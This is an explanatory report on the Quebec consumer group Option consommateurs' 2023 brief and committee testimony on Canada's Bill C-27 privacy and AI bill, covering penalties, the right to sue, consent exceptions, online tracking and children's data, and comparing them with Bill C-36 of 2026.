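# Option consommateurs on Canada's Bill C-27: its brief, its testimony and what became of them

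## Option consommateurs, Bill C-27 and how the bill died

Option consommateurs, a Quebec consumer association, filed a written brief on Bill C-27 dated 17 November 2023, and two of its lawyers testified before a House of Commons committee on 30 November. The 2022 federal bill would have replaced Canada's privacy law for businesses and created the country's first federal law on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It was still before the committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so it never became law. The government tabled a new privacy bill, Bill C-36, in June 2026.

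The brief contains 13 recommendations, all on the privacy part of Bill C-27. Two deal with enforcement, three with children, five with people's control over their data, two with security and one with what happens to online accounts after death. The group did not ask for a change to the AI part in either the brief or the testimony. Its demand closest to AI was that the privacy law include a right to have automated decisions, such as a refusal of credit, reviewed.

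### The association and its lawyers

Option consommateurs is a non-profit and registered charity founded in 1983. Its *Consultation sur la puissance de calcul pour l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024) lists legal information, budget advice and information sessions among the group's services. The group also lobbies decision-makers and brings class actions, lawsuits in which one party sues on behalf of many people with the same claim.

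Option consommateurs has long worked on privacy. Its brief on the bill, *Projet de loi C-27* (2023), traces this interest to the group's early contact with people who had trouble with identity theft or credit agencies. In the 1990s, the group intervened when Quebec adopted a privacy law for private companies. It has since published reports on online advertising (2015), digital accounts after death (2017) and parents who post about their children (2019), and the brief draws on all three. Option consommateurs (2017) had already told the House of Commons that social change made it imperative to revise the federal law.

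Option consommateurs also brings class actions. In one of them, it accuses Google of breaking privacy law in how it collects data from people who use its services or visit sites that contain its tools. The group therefore had a direct interest in Bill C-27's conditions for suing a company, and its brief cites the Google case as an example of a lawsuit that the bill might have prevented.

The two witnesses were Alexandre Plourde, a lawyer and analyst who had written the 2015 and 2017 reports, and Sara Eve Levac, also a lawyer with the group.

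### Three acts in one bill

Bill C-27 was meant to replace the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which took effect in 2001. PIPEDA governs how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information. The Privacy Commissioner, an independent federal officer, investigates complaints under the act and can recommend that a company make changes, but cannot fine it.

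François-Philippe Champagne, then minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced the bill on 16 June 2022. It contained three separate acts:

- The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have taken the place of PIPEDA's privacy rules.
- A second act would have set up the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal, to impose penalties on companies and hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions.
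- The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have regulated certain AI systems.

Bill C-27 added AIDA to two proposals from an earlier bill. Bill C-11, introduced in November 2020, had proposed a privacy act and a tribunal with the same names as those in C-27, but it died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election.

A Quebec association has a stake in a federal privacy law because both levels of government regulate the same people's data. The provinces have authority over civil law, and a province's privacy law replaces PIPEDA within the province if Ottawa accepts it as substantially similar, as it does Quebec's. PIPEDA still covers banks, telephone companies, airlines and data that cross a provincial border. A Montreal resident can therefore have different rights against a local shop than against a bank.

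In 2021 Quebec reformed its privacy law through Bill 64, now known as Law 25, which some speakers in Ottawa called "Bill 25". Option consommateurs had taken part in the Quebec consultations on the reform in 2020. In its brief on C-27, the group compares the federal bill with Quebec's law on five subjects (penalties, lawsuits, the right to be forgotten, the transfer of data between companies, and privacy assessments) and finds the federal bill weaker on all five. On four of them the comparison had some practical force, since rules that companies already had to follow in Quebec were hard to call unworkable in Ontario. Quebec's rule on transferring data came into force only on 22 September 2024, so nobody had yet seen it work when the group cited it.

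Option consommateurs believed that the federal bill could not validly displace lawsuits under Quebec law, but it expected companies to argue in court that it did. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, also raised possible inconsistencies between the two laws in committee in September 2024, according to openparliament.ca's republished transcript, *Evidence of meeting #134 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

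### The minister's letter and the hearings

A Canadian government bill gets its first reading when a minister tables it. At second reading, the House of Commons debates and votes on the bill's principle. A committee then hears invited witnesses, accepts written briefs from anyone interested, and goes through the bill clause by clause, voting on amendments. The House votes again on the result, and the Senate repeats the process. The House approved Bill C-27 at second reading on 24 April 2023 and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), the last stage it reached.

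Hearings opened on 26 September 2023 with Champagne, who announced that the government would amend its own bill but did not supply the wording. Two days later the committee demanded the wording. IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws* reported that members wanted the exact text so that witnesses could comment on it. In early October the minister sent a letter with details but still no wording, and on 17 October the committee ordered him to produce the privacy amendments by that Friday.

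He sent them by letter on 20 October. Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments*, a chronology by the law firm Gowling WLG, sorts them into three groups: recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, stronger protection for children, and more room for the Privacy Commissioner to settle cases by agreement with a company. Only a committee vote could change the bill, so for the rest of the hearings witnesses had to comment on both the existing text and the promised changes.

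Option consommateurs' brief takes account of the letter of 20 October on the conditions for lawsuits and on children's data, where it calls the proposed change insufficient. It could not do the same for the AIDA amendments, because the minister sent their text only on 28 November, eleven days after the date of the brief and two days before the testimony. The group gave no reason for not addressing AIDA. The late text may have been part of the reason, but two of the academics who appeared with Plourde and Levac spent their opening statements on AI.

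That hearing was the committee's hundredth meeting of the session. The transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 100* (2023), shows that it followed the usual format. Each organisation or individual had about five minutes for a statement, and members of Parliament (MPs) then took turns asking questions, the first of them for six minutes. The other witnesses were Sébastien Gambs of the Université du Québec à Montréal, Sehl Mellouli of Université Laval, and Philippe Letarte of Flinks, a financial technology company. Plourde told the members that there was time for only two subjects. He covered the first, the bill's weak deterrent effect and the obstacles to lawsuits, and Levac covered the second, children's privacy. For most of the rest, Plourde referred the members to the brief.

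Option consommateurs' submission was one of many. In early 2024 the Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull answered witnesses who found the consultation inadequate by citing a total of 86 witnesses, 20 meetings and 59 written briefs (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology*). A Mondaq chronology from November 2024 counts 31 meetings but only 69 witnesses. The committee had begun voting on amendments by then, which explains the extra meetings but not the lower number of witnesses. The chronology also reports that harms from AI came up in 65% of meetings, the tribunal in 60% and children's privacy in 53%, so Plourde and Levac had picked subjects the members were already discussing.

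### Stuck on clause 2

The committee began its clause-by-clause study on 8 April 2024. Clause 2 contained the entire CPPA, and the members never got past it.

According to openparliament.ca, the committee had reached amendment CPC-9 by meeting 125, on 27 May. The amendment, from the Conservatives, then the official opposition, would have moved the tribunal's powers to the Privacy Commissioner. This was close to the first recommendation in Option consommateurs' brief, which asked that the Commissioner be able to impose penalties directly, though nothing links the amendment to that brief in particular. The bill stalled on this question, with both the group and the opposition wanting the Commissioner to have more power than the government had offered.

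The study stopped for the summer two days later, and the committee was still on CPC-9 when it resumed in September. On 23 September the members agreed to put the bill aside for a study of credit card practices and return to it on 21 October, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024). One meeting reserved for the bill remained before this pause, on 26 September. It opened with a dispute over documents from a federal green technology fund, according to the committee's *Evidence Number 136* (2024). The committee then spent less than five minutes on CPC-9, by the time marks in the transcript, before the Conservative MP Rick Perkins moved a motion on electric vehicle factories. The chair sent home the officials who had come to answer questions about the bill.

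Later that morning the members argued over who was to blame for the delay. Champagne had told reporters that the opposition had spent a year slowing the bill down. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party replied that the government side had been delaying too, and Turnbull objected to the word "filibuster". But both men saw the tribunal as the obstacle. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Masse calls it "the major blocking point" and Turnbull speaks of an impasse over it. Masse also doubted that Parliament could get to the AI part, even if it sat for its full term.

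A later account, the law firm Fasken's 2026 bulletin *Bill C-36*, puts more weight on AI. It attributes Bill C-27's slow progress to AIDA and the decision to tie privacy reform to it. The two explanations fit different stages. AIDA took up much of the hearings and led to repeated attempts to split the bill. A Conservative motion of June 2023, summarised by openparliament.ca, sought to divide it into three, and MPs debated a split into two in May 2024. But voting stopped because of the tribunal, before the committee reached AIDA's clauses.

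The committee did not resume its study on 21 October as planned. On 21 November it confirmed that the study would stay paused until at least February 2025. According to Mondaq, the committee had considered eleven amendments by that November, and many more remained.

Bill C-27 died before February. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced plans to resign, and on his advice the Governor General prorogued Parliament until 24 March, which ended the session without an election. When a session ends, a government bill that has not passed both chambers "dies on the order paper", the list of business before the House. The government can introduce it again in the next session, and the House can agree to take it up at the stage it had reached, but neither happens automatically. Parliament dissolved for an election in March before a new session could begin, and the bill had no standing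 in the new Parliament that met in May 2025.

No second brief or appearance by Option consommateurs on Bill C-27 is known from 2024. In April, Option consommateurs (2024) filed a brief on Bill C-59, which amended competition law. In October, it answered a federal industry department consultation on computing power for AI. That submission describes AIDA and notes that the criteria for a "high-impact" system were left to future regulations, but it proposes no amendment. In November, Option consommateurs (2024) asked a special commission in Quebec to add the best interests of the child to the province's privacy law for businesses. It had requested the same addition to Bill C-27 a year earlier, which suggests that the group treated Quebec's law as a minimum and also saw gaps in it.

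### Bill C-36

On 15 June 2026 Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, tabled Bill C-36. It would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. This is the third attempt at the reform, after Bills C-11 and C-27. The bill contains no separate AI law and no tribunal. It would also move oversight of businesses from the Privacy Commissioner to a new commission.

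According to Fasken, the new act is structured like the CPPA and repeats most of its rules. It also includes many of the changes that the INDU committee voted for in 2024, among them the description of privacy as a fundamental right. Several provisions that Option consommateurs criticised in 2023 are therefore back before Parliament, some of them altered.

In July, Bill C-36 was at second reading and had not yet been debated (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). On 1 December, Morin (2026) reported in *Le projet de loi C-36 à l’étude* that MPs were beginning to study it. The Bloc Québécois supports the bill in principle but objects that the new privacy commissioner would answer only to the government. Even if the bill passes quickly, the act cannot operate until the new commission exists, and the commission depends on another bill, C-34,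 which deals with online harms. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives about 2030 as the expected date for the act to take effect.

Option consommateurs does not appear to have commented publicly on Bill C-36, so any comparison between its 2023 demands and the new bill can be based only on the two texts.

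## Getting a company penalised, or suing it

A privacy law can let the authorities penalise a company that misuses personal data, and let the people affected sue it. Option consommateurs thought Bill C-27 would make both too difficult. In its brief, the group argued that a law deters companies only if breaking it costs more than obeying it, and that even the strictest rules would be of limited use without sanctions.

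### The route to a penalty

The CPPA would have brought administrative monetary penalties, which need no criminal prosecution, into federal privacy law. A case would have gone through four steps:

1. A person complains to the Privacy Commissioner, who can also open a case without a complaint.
2. The Commissioner investigates. The company can end the matter by signing a compliance agreement, a settlement in which it undertakes to follow the law.
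3. If the Commissioner finds a breach, the Commissioner can order the company to comply and, for certain breaches, recommend a penalty.
4. The tribunal decides whether to impose the penalty and sets the amount.

The maximum penalty was $10 million or 3% of the company's gross global revenue, whichever was greater. The 3% figure applied to companies with more than about $333 million in revenue, so a company with $2 billion would have faced up to $60 million. For smaller companies the maximum was $10 million, which is a fifth of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 million.

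The CPPA also provided for prosecution and fines for a small number of offences committed knowingly. The fines could reach $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), a comparison of the new bill with its predecessors by the law firm Osler.

The group welcomed these amounts. It doubted that companies would often have to pay them.

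### Two objections to the penalties

The tribunal could impose a penalty only for breaches listed in the act. The list left out section 12, which allowed companies to collect and use data only for appropriate purposes. This is one of the most general protections in privacy law, because it limits what a company may do even when its paperwork is in order. The Privacy Commissioner had already criticised the limited list in a submission of April 2023, which the group's brief cites. The Commissioner could still have ordered a company that broke section 12 to stop, but the company would have paid no penalty for what it had already done.

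The group also objected to the tribunal's role. The Commissioner could only recommend a penalty, so a second body would have to act in every case before the company owed anything. Option consommateurs expected long delays, though the tribunal did not yet exist and the brief gives no estimate of how long a case would take. Still, the extra step would have applied even to a company that did not want to contest the penalty.

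The group wanted the Commissioner to impose penalties directly, and for any breach of the act. Its model was Quebec, where the privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can penalise many breaches without going to an outside tribunal. The request went a little further than Quebec's law, which does not cover every breach. A company penalised in Quebec can ask another member of the regulator's oversight division to re-examine the penalty, and then go to the Court of Québec. Direct penalties therefore do not remove the delay in a disputed case, but they do leave it to the company to start the dispute.

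According to the brief, Quebec's reform sent companies a strong signal, and they began preparing without waiting for enforcement. The group doubted the federal bill would have the same effect in the rest of Canada. It gave no figures on compliance in Quebec, so its comparison shows that direct penalties were legally workable but not how much they changed companies' behaviour.

### Too much power for one office?

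Members of Parliament raised the question twice at the hearing on 30 November 2023, according to the *Evidence* (2023) of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Brian Masse asked the witnesses to choose between a stronger Commissioner and a tribunal. Plourde repeated the group's position and said that by the time the Commissioner decided on a penalty, the office would have dealt with the company at length and warned it several times. He saw no reason to slow the process after that.

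Iqwinder Gaheer, a Liberal, then asked whether the group's proposal would concentrate too much power in the Commissioner. That concern is the main argument for a tribunal. Under the proposal, the same office would investigate a company, conclude that it had broken the law and set a penalty that could reach tens of millions of dollars. A tribunal that took no part in the investigation would be better placed to notice the office's mistakes.

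Plourde answered that Quebec had just given its consumer protection office the power to impose penalties directly. He added that the federal bill gave companies many chances to comply, through discussions and compliance agreements, so that a penalty would come only as a last resort. This is a good answer to the fear that the Commissioner would fine companies too readily, but it doesn't address the worry about one office being both investigator and judge, which applies however rarely the office uses the power. Quebec's re-examination and court challenge answer that worry better, but the brief mentions them only in a footnote.

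Plourde called the group's views on the tribunal "mixed". He said a specialised body could bring expertise to privacy cases, but he was uneasy about its power to overturn the decisions of a Commissioner the group trusted. He said the basic problem was the Commissioner's inability to impose penalties, more than the tribunal's existence.

None of the other witnesses that day defended the tribunal. Gambs preferred to strengthen the Commissioner and add expertise on fairness and explanations of AI decisions. Mellouli said his answer was similar, though he spoke mostly about how to check the data used to train AI systems. Letarte had no view on which body should have the power.

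### Section 107 and the right to sue

A penalty goes to the public treasury. A person who has lost money because a company mishandled their data has to get compensation some other way, usually in court. Section 107 of the CPPA created a private right of action, a right written into the act for individuals to sue a company that broke it. People could use it only in one of four situations:

- The Privacy Commissioner had investigated and found that the company broke the act.
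- The tribunal had reached that conclusion on appeal.
- The company had signed a compliance agreement that did not provide for damages. The minister's letter of October 2023 added this case.
- A court had convicted the company of an offence under the act and fined it.

The minister's addition closed a gap in the original text. A company could have protected itself from lawsuits by settling with the Commissioner, because a compliance agreement ends a case without a finding.

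All four situations depend on a public authority acting first. Plourde told the committee about a consumer whose complaint the Commissioner refuses to take up or closes without a finding. That consumer could not sue under the act, however strong their case.

The Privacy Commissioner had opposed an identical provision in Bill C-11. Option consommateurs quotes the office's 2021 submission on that bill, in which the office warned that people would file more complaints simply to be able to sue, and that a final finding could take years if the company appealed. The office also said that its resources were limited and that people needed to be able to go to court when it could not help them. This strongly supports the group's argument, since the office was asking for less control over who could sue.

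### The case against Google

The group's class action against Google over its data collection shows how section 107 would have worked. The lawsuit did not come out of a complaint to the Privacy Commissioner, who had made no finding on the facts behind it. A tribunal therefore had no finding to confirm, and the case did not rest on a settlement or a conviction either. In November 2023, the group was still presenting its claims as allegations it had to prove.

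If section 107 had been in force, the group could not have relied on the new federal right to sue, but the action also rests on other laws, so this alone would not necessarily have ended it. The group worried more that Google or another large company would argue that section 107 was the only way to sue over a breach of the federal act, and that it ruled out claims under Quebec's civil law. The group expected years of constitutional litigation over this, and warned that the consequences for consumers would be catastrophic if the courts agreed with the companies.

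Class actions are especially vulnerable to this kind of delay. Each person's loss from online tracking is usually too small to justify an individual lawsuit, so people can claim only as a group, and a preliminary constitutional dispute can hold up everyone's claim. The brief also cites a 2001 Supreme Court of Canada decision, *Western Canadian Shopping Centres Inc. v. Dutton*, which recognised deterring companies as one of the purposes of class actions. A provision that blocks class actions therefore weakens enforcement as well as compensation.

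### Quebec, Europe and the existing federal law

Quebec's privacy law for businesses does not require a decision by the regulator before a lawsuit. Its 2021 reform also made lawsuits more costly for companies. If a company unlawfully infringes someone's privacy rights and causes them harm, intentionally or through gross fault, the court must award punitive damages of at least $1,000. If each member of a class of 100,000 people received that minimum, the total would be $100 million. A federal penalty could reach that amount only for a company with more than $3.3 billion in revenue. The $100 million total assumes that the class can prove intent or gross fault, which an ordinary security failure may not involve.

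The brief also cites article 79 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to go to court if they believe a company has violated their rights by processing their data unlawfully, whether or not they have complained to a regulator.

PIPEDA is closer to section 107 than either of these, because it also sends people to the Privacy Commissioner first. Once the Commissioner has issued a report on a complaint, the person who complained can apply to the Federal Court, which can award damages, including for humiliation. They can do this even if the Commissioner rejected their complaint, which section 107 would not have allowed. But section 107 would have let anyone affected by a proven breach sue, even if they had never complained, in either the Federal Court or a provincial superior court. One finding by the Commissioner could then have supported a class action by thousands of people.

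### What the group's amendment would have done

Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois said the group was asking to remove all restrictions on consumers' right to sue. Plourde then explained a narrower amendment, which would have added a subsection stating that section 107 did not exclude remedies under provincial civil law, so that people could use them as well as the federal remedy.

In Quebec, this would have protected claims under the Civil Code, punitive damages, and class actions like the one against Google. Elsewhere, it would have preserved each province's existing remedies, which vary widely. Some provinces, including British Columbia and Manitoba, have statutes that let people sue for invasion of privacy. In Ontario, people depend largely on judge-made law, and in 2022 the Court of Appeal refused to apply the province's main privacy tort to companies whose only fault was failing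 to keep hackers out.

A person in Toronto whose bank misused their data would therefore have gained little from the amendment. To sue under the federal act, they would still have needed a finding, a settlement without damages or a conviction. Option consommateurs praises the GDPR in its brief for giving people an unconditional right to sue, but the amendment would not have created one in Canada. The amendment was mainly a defence of Quebec law, although the brief presents the problem as one of access to justice for all Canadians.

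The committee does not appear to have changed section 107. Voting almost certainly stalled before the committee reached a provision so late in the CPPA.

### Penalties and lawsuits under Bill C-36

Bill C-36 meets some of the group's demands, though nothing in it points to the group as the source.

| | CPPA | The group's request | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets a penalty | The tribunal, on the Privacy Commissioner's recommendation | The Privacy Commissioner | A new privacy commissioner, subject to review by other members of a new commission |
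| Breaches that carry one | A list | Any breach | A longer list |
| Maximum | $10 million or 3% of global revenue | No change | $10 million or 3% of global revenue |
| Who may sue under the act | People affected, after a finding, a settlement without damages or a conviction | No change | Much the same |
| Lawsuits under provincial law | No clause preserving them | A clause preserving them | A clause preserving them |

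The maximum penalty still gets the most attention. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026), a report for the advertising industry, opens with it. The maximum covers all the breaches found in a single investigation, so a company that has broken ten rules faces the same limit as one that has broken one.

The procedure under Bill C-36 is quite different. The new privacy commissioner sends the company a notice that sets out the breach and any penalty, and the company normally has 30 days to ask for a review. If nobody contests the notice, the law treats the breach as established and the company owes the money. If the company contests it, other members of the commission decide the case, and their decision can be appealed to the Federal Court. The person who complained can also ask for a review, for instance if the penalty seems too low. This is close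 to the Quebec model, in which only disputed cases need a further decision and so take longer.

The bill also partly addresses the worry about one office acting as investigator and judge. The privacy commissioner cannot take part in the review, but the members who conduct it belong to the same commission, which Osler describes as a body of three to five people. At least one of them also works with the privacy commissioner in the commission's privacy division. The bill states that this work alone does not disqualify a member from hearing a case.

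Collecting data for inappropriate purposes is now on the list of breaches that carry a penalty, which fills the gap the group had singled out. The list still omits breaches of section 63, which covers people's access to their own data and their right to contest automated decisions, and section 57, on sending data abroad. The new commission could order a company to comply with either section, but it could not penalise the original breach.

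A company can also avoid a penalty by showing that it took proper care to prevent the breach, or that it was following an approved certification programme (a privacy code with independent checks). Certification could also block lawsuits, although Osler notes that people can still sue a certified company. The bill lets the privacy commissioner decline a complaint on a subject the company's certification covers, and without an investigation there would be no finding on which to base a lawsuit under the act.

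The right to sue, now in section 132, has another weakness. It lets people sue after a compliance agreement that doesn't include damages, but only if the agreement falls under section 103, which covers agreements signed after a company receives a notice. Under section 102, a company can sign an agreement earlier, during the investigation, and the commissioner then cannot issue a notice on the same matter. As the bill is worded, a company that settles early enough and keeps to the agreement could avoid lawsuits under the act. The minister had tried to close this gap in the 2023 letter.

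The group's clearest gain is subsection 132(3), under which the new right to sue does not limit a person's civil remedies under another federal act, a provincial act or the common law. Plourde asked for almost exactly this clause. If the Google case began under the new act, the group still could not use section 132 without a finding, but Google would find it much harder to argue that the section excluded Quebec law. Google could still argue that a Quebec court should not decide for itself whether a company broke the federal act.

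### The dispute over the new commission

Option consommateurs wanted the independent Privacy Commissioner to have the power to impose penalties. Bill C-36 would give that power to the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, which would also enforce a proposed law on social media, chatbots and other online services. The cabinet would appoint the commission's members, one of whom would serve as privacy commissioner for the private sector. According to Osler, neither the commission nor its privacy commissioner would be an independent agent of Parliament, and the commission would report through a minister.

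Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* reported in July 2026 that the plan divided experts. A single regulator has some practical advantages. For example, a chatbot that collects children's data and shows them harmful content would fall under both laws, and one body could deal with the whole case.

*Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign by the digital rights group OpenMedia, asks people to write to their MP in defence of the Privacy Commissioner. It welcomes the bill's stronger rights on consent and deletion but objects that the new commission would answer to the minister of artificial intelligence, who is also responsible for attracting foreign investment in AI. The Bloc Québécois has raised a similar objection.

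The bill's text gives these critics some support. The commission and its privacy commissioner must consider the importance of economic growth, competition and innovation, alongside factors such as the sensitivity of the data and the best interests of children. The minister can also ask the commission for research and guidance for companies. These provisions do not prove that the commission would be lenient with companies, and its decisions on penalties could go to the Federal Court. But Plourde had defended direct penalties partly by arguing that the Privacy Commissioner's office could be trusted with them, and that argument does not necessarily apply to a regulator appointed by the cabinet.

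## Controlling what companies do with personal data

Eleven of the brief's 13 recommendations concern the rules for companies, rather than the penalties and lawsuits that follow when a company breaks them. Option consommateurs thought the rules gave people too little control over their data and too little protection.

### Using data without consent

The CPPA kept PIPEDA's basic principle that a company needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose their data. Consent normally had to be express, but a company could rely on implied consent if that was appropriate given how sensitive the data was and what the person would reasonably expect. For example, someone who orders a book implicitly agrees that the shop can use their address to deliver it.

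The act then listed many exceptions. The one that worried the group most was section 18, which let a company collect or use data without the person's knowledge or consent for two kinds of purpose:

- **Business activities:** providing a product or service the person had requested, keeping the company's systems secure, or making a product safe. The government could add other activities by regulation.
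- **Legitimate interests:** any activity in which the company had a legitimate interest that outweighed the potential adverse effects on the person.

In both cases, the company could use the data only if a reasonable person would expect it to, and it could not use the data to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions.

The group wanted to delete the whole section. It feared that companies would pass off marketing and advertising as "necessary" to a service, and that regulations would widen the exception further. It also argued that companies didn't need an exception that let them act without the customer's knowledge, because implied consent already covered most of what a requested service requires.

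The advertising argument is weaker than it looks because section 18 excluded activities meant to influence what people buy, as most targeted advertising is. The brief doesn't mention this condition. The argument about implied consent is better but needs a qualification, because the CPPA as drafted barred companies from relying on implied consent for activities covered by section 18. Deleting section 18 would also have removed that bar and let companies go back to implied consent, which they already use under PIPEDA.

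A company that relies on consent has to explain what it is doing, and the person can later withdraw consent. Section 18 did not require companies to explain this to each person or let them opt out.

Businesses have a reasonable case for the exception. A bank that monitors its systems for intruders can't sensibly let customers withdraw from the monitoring. Osler notes that the exception gives companies a statutory basis for routine operations that now depend on implied consent. It could also reduce the number of consent requests, which many people accept without reading. The GDPR recognises legitimate interests too, and Quebec's law lets companies reuse data without consent when they need it to deliver a requested product or service. The brief does not discuss these provisions, though it cites both laws as models on other points. But the GDPR also lets people object to processing based on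 legitimate interests, and a company must always respect an objection to direct marketing. A similar right in section 18 would have answered much of the group's concern without deleting the exception.

Flinks, which carries data between banks and financial apps, took a middle position. It wanted Canada to adopt open banking, a system in which customers can direct their bank to share their data with other firms. Its head of policy, Philippe Letarte, told the committee that the bill defined neither "legitimate interest" nor "adverse effect", so each company would decide for itself whether its use of data qualified. He did not oppose section 18 itself, but he wanted definitions or criteria and cited Europe and Australia as examples. He said people would stop trusting open banking if companies could use the exception to exploit data for purposes customers had not agreed to.

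Letarte also showed why the test would be hard to apply. A company could infer from someone's spending that they had started a diet or changed jobs, then offer them a discount. The customer would save money, but Letarte thought no company should know that much about a person. Rick Perkins, who described himself as a marketer, said about another loosely worded exception that he was always looking for holes he could "drive a truck through".

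Bill C-36 keeps section 18 and widens it. A company could also disclose data to others on the basis of a legitimate interest, which the CPPA did not allow. It would have to weigh only "reasonably foreseeable" adverse effects, where the CPPA referred to any potential effect. The company would first have to carry out a privacy impact assessment, a study of the risks to the people concerned, and show it to the new commission on request. The ban on using the data to influence people remains. Both the group and Flinks asked for a definition of "legitimate interest", but the bill still doesn't include one.

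### One refusal for all online tracking

Even where the law requires consent, people have to give or refuse it one website at a time. The brief describes how companies use tracking technologies to follow people across sites and combine the results into advertising profiles. Plourde's 2015 study of technology companies' privacy policies found that the companies could record almost anything a user did, including purchases, time spent on a site and the position of the cursor.

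Some companies offer ways to opt out, but the group considered them little known and hard to find. For example, an advertising industry tool called WebChoices lets people refuse targeted advertisements. Plourde told the committee that such tools do not stop companies from collecting the data behind the advertisements. To avoid collection, people have to block cookies (small files that let a site recognise a browser) or install special software.

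The group proposed letting people refuse tracking by all companies with a single setting. Browsers already had a setting called "Do Not Track", which sends a signal to each site a person visits. Sites could ignore it, and the brief cites privacy policies in which four companies, including Microsoft, LinkedIn and Roblox, indicated that they might. Under the proposal, companies would have had to obey the signal or a similar setting on a phone. Plourde presented this as a solution to "consent fatigue", the habit of clicking "accept" to get rid of another pop-up window.

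Joël Lightbound, the committee's chair, asked Plourde which clause the group wanted to amend. Plourde couldn't recall the number but suggested adding to the consent provisions a general right to refuse, which could cover certain types of data, such as browsing history. Lightbound invited the group to send a proposal and said there was still time to consider it, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. It is unclear whether the group ever filed any wording.

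Perkins compared the idea to Canada's do-not-call list, which lets people stop most telemarketing calls by registering their number once. Plourde liked the analogy because people on the list don't have to phone each telemarketer to refuse. Unlike the list, a browser signal needs no central register, which is an advantage because a register would have to identify the people who don't want to be tracked. But unlawful tracking is usually harder to notice than an unwanted call, so a regulator would need to test websites itself instead of waiting for complaints.

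The proposal was workable. California already required companies to honour a browser signal that opts users out of the sale of their personal data, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case partly about its failure to do so. Canada would still have had to decide whether a signal sent by default counts, since advertisers can argue that the user has not chosen anything. It would also have had to decide whether sites could ask people to make exceptions, which could bring the pop-ups back.

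The consent rules in Bill C-36 don't require companies to obey such a signal, but they do help in other ways. A company must explain in plain language what it collects and name the third parties, or types of third parties, that may receive the data. It can't obtain consent through deceptive practices, or make a service conditional on consent to uses the service doesn't need. But a person who wants to withdraw consent has to notify each company, so the burden Plourde described would remain.

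### Children and the limits of "sensitive" data

The CPPA treated all personal information about minors as sensitive. This would have affected how companies obtained consent, how well they secured the data and how long they kept it. In October 2023 the minister proposed that section 12, the rule on appropriate purposes, mention the sensitivity of minors' data. Option consommateurs thought this was not enough and asked for a ban on commercial use of children's data, a duty to act in the child's best interests, and a clearer French text on children's right to act for themselves.

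The group based the ban on a 2021 document from the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child, which recommends that states prohibit the profiling or targeting of children of any age for commercial purposes. Levac told MPs that nothing in Bill C-27 prohibited these practices. But the brief's formal recommendation is much broader, a ban on all commercial use of children's personal information. The CPPA mainly governed commercial activity, so a literal ban would have covered almost everything a company does with a child's data, including using a teenager's address to deliver a pair of shoes. A ban on only profiling and targeting is easier to defend and is probably what the group meant. It would still require companies to know which users are children, and checking ages can mean collecting more data from everyone.

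The best-interests test comes from the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Option consommateurs wanted it to apply to every decision about a child's data, from collection to deletion, and gave two examples to show why treating that data as sensitive was not enough.

In the first example, a mobile game detects that a child has not opened it for a few hours and sends a notification to bring the child back. A company that considered only the sensitivity of the data could conclude that it may use the time of the last login this way, as long as it protects that information against a breach. Under a best-interests test, the company would consider whether the practice helps the child's psychological, cognitive and social development. The group thought the practice could well fail that test, because such games can be addictive.

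In the other example, a parent who has abused a child asks for the child's medical information. The information is clearly sensitive, but that doesn't stop the parent from seeing it, because the parent is exercising the child's own right of access. To refuse, the company would need a reason related to the child's welfare.

Both examples work because sensitivity mostly determines how carefully a company must handle data, not whether a use is good for the child. The group somewhat overstated the problem with the game, though. Section 12 already required a company's purposes to be what a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and a regulator could have found that drawing a child back every few hours was not. The example of the abusive parent is more convincing, because section 12 governed a company's collection, use and disclosure of data for its own purposes and was poorly suited to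 a family conflict over access.

A judge who applies a best-interests test in a custody case hears evidence about one child, but a game company would be applying it to millions of children it has never met, and its income may depend on the answer. The test would therefore have needed guidance from the regulator and real penalties to have much effect.

Brad Vis, a Conservative, asked about internet-connected toys such as those made by VTech. Levac replied that the best-interests test would apply from a toy's design to its marketing and to any later decision about the child's data.

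Bill C-36 takes up part of this. It defines a child as anyone under 18 and continues to treat children's data as sensitive. But the duty to consider children's best interests falls on the new commission, its privacy commissioner and its privacy division, not on companies. The game's developer would not have to apply the test before sending notifications, although the commissioner would have to consider children's interests when handling a complaint. The developer still couldn't use section 18 to avoid asking for consent, because the notifications are meant to influence the child's behaviour.

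The bill changes little for the child with an abusive parent. A company can choose to release sensitive medical information through a medical practitioner, who might notice a danger, but it doesn't have to. PIPEDA lets a company refuse access if disclosure could threaten another person's life or security, and Osler reports that the new bill substantially preserves PIPEDA's grounds for refusal. This could help in the most dangerous cases, but it is much narrower than a test based on the child's interests, which would also cover a child who is safe but wants to keep a conversation with a doctor private. The bill contains no general ban on profiling children for commercial purposes.

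### A difference between the French and English texts

The English version of section 4(a) of the CPPA let a parent, guardian or tutor exercise a child's rights "unless the minor wishes to personally exercise those rights" and was capable of doing so. The French version let a parent or tutor act for a minor who had neither the capacity nor the will to exercise them ("qui n'a ni la capacité ni la volonté").

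Option consommateurs objected that only the English version expressly recognised a child's right to act alone. It gave the example of a child who wants to remove information their parents posted on social media. Since the act did not apply to individuals who used data for purely personal purposes, the child would have had to ask the platform to remove it, rather than the parents.

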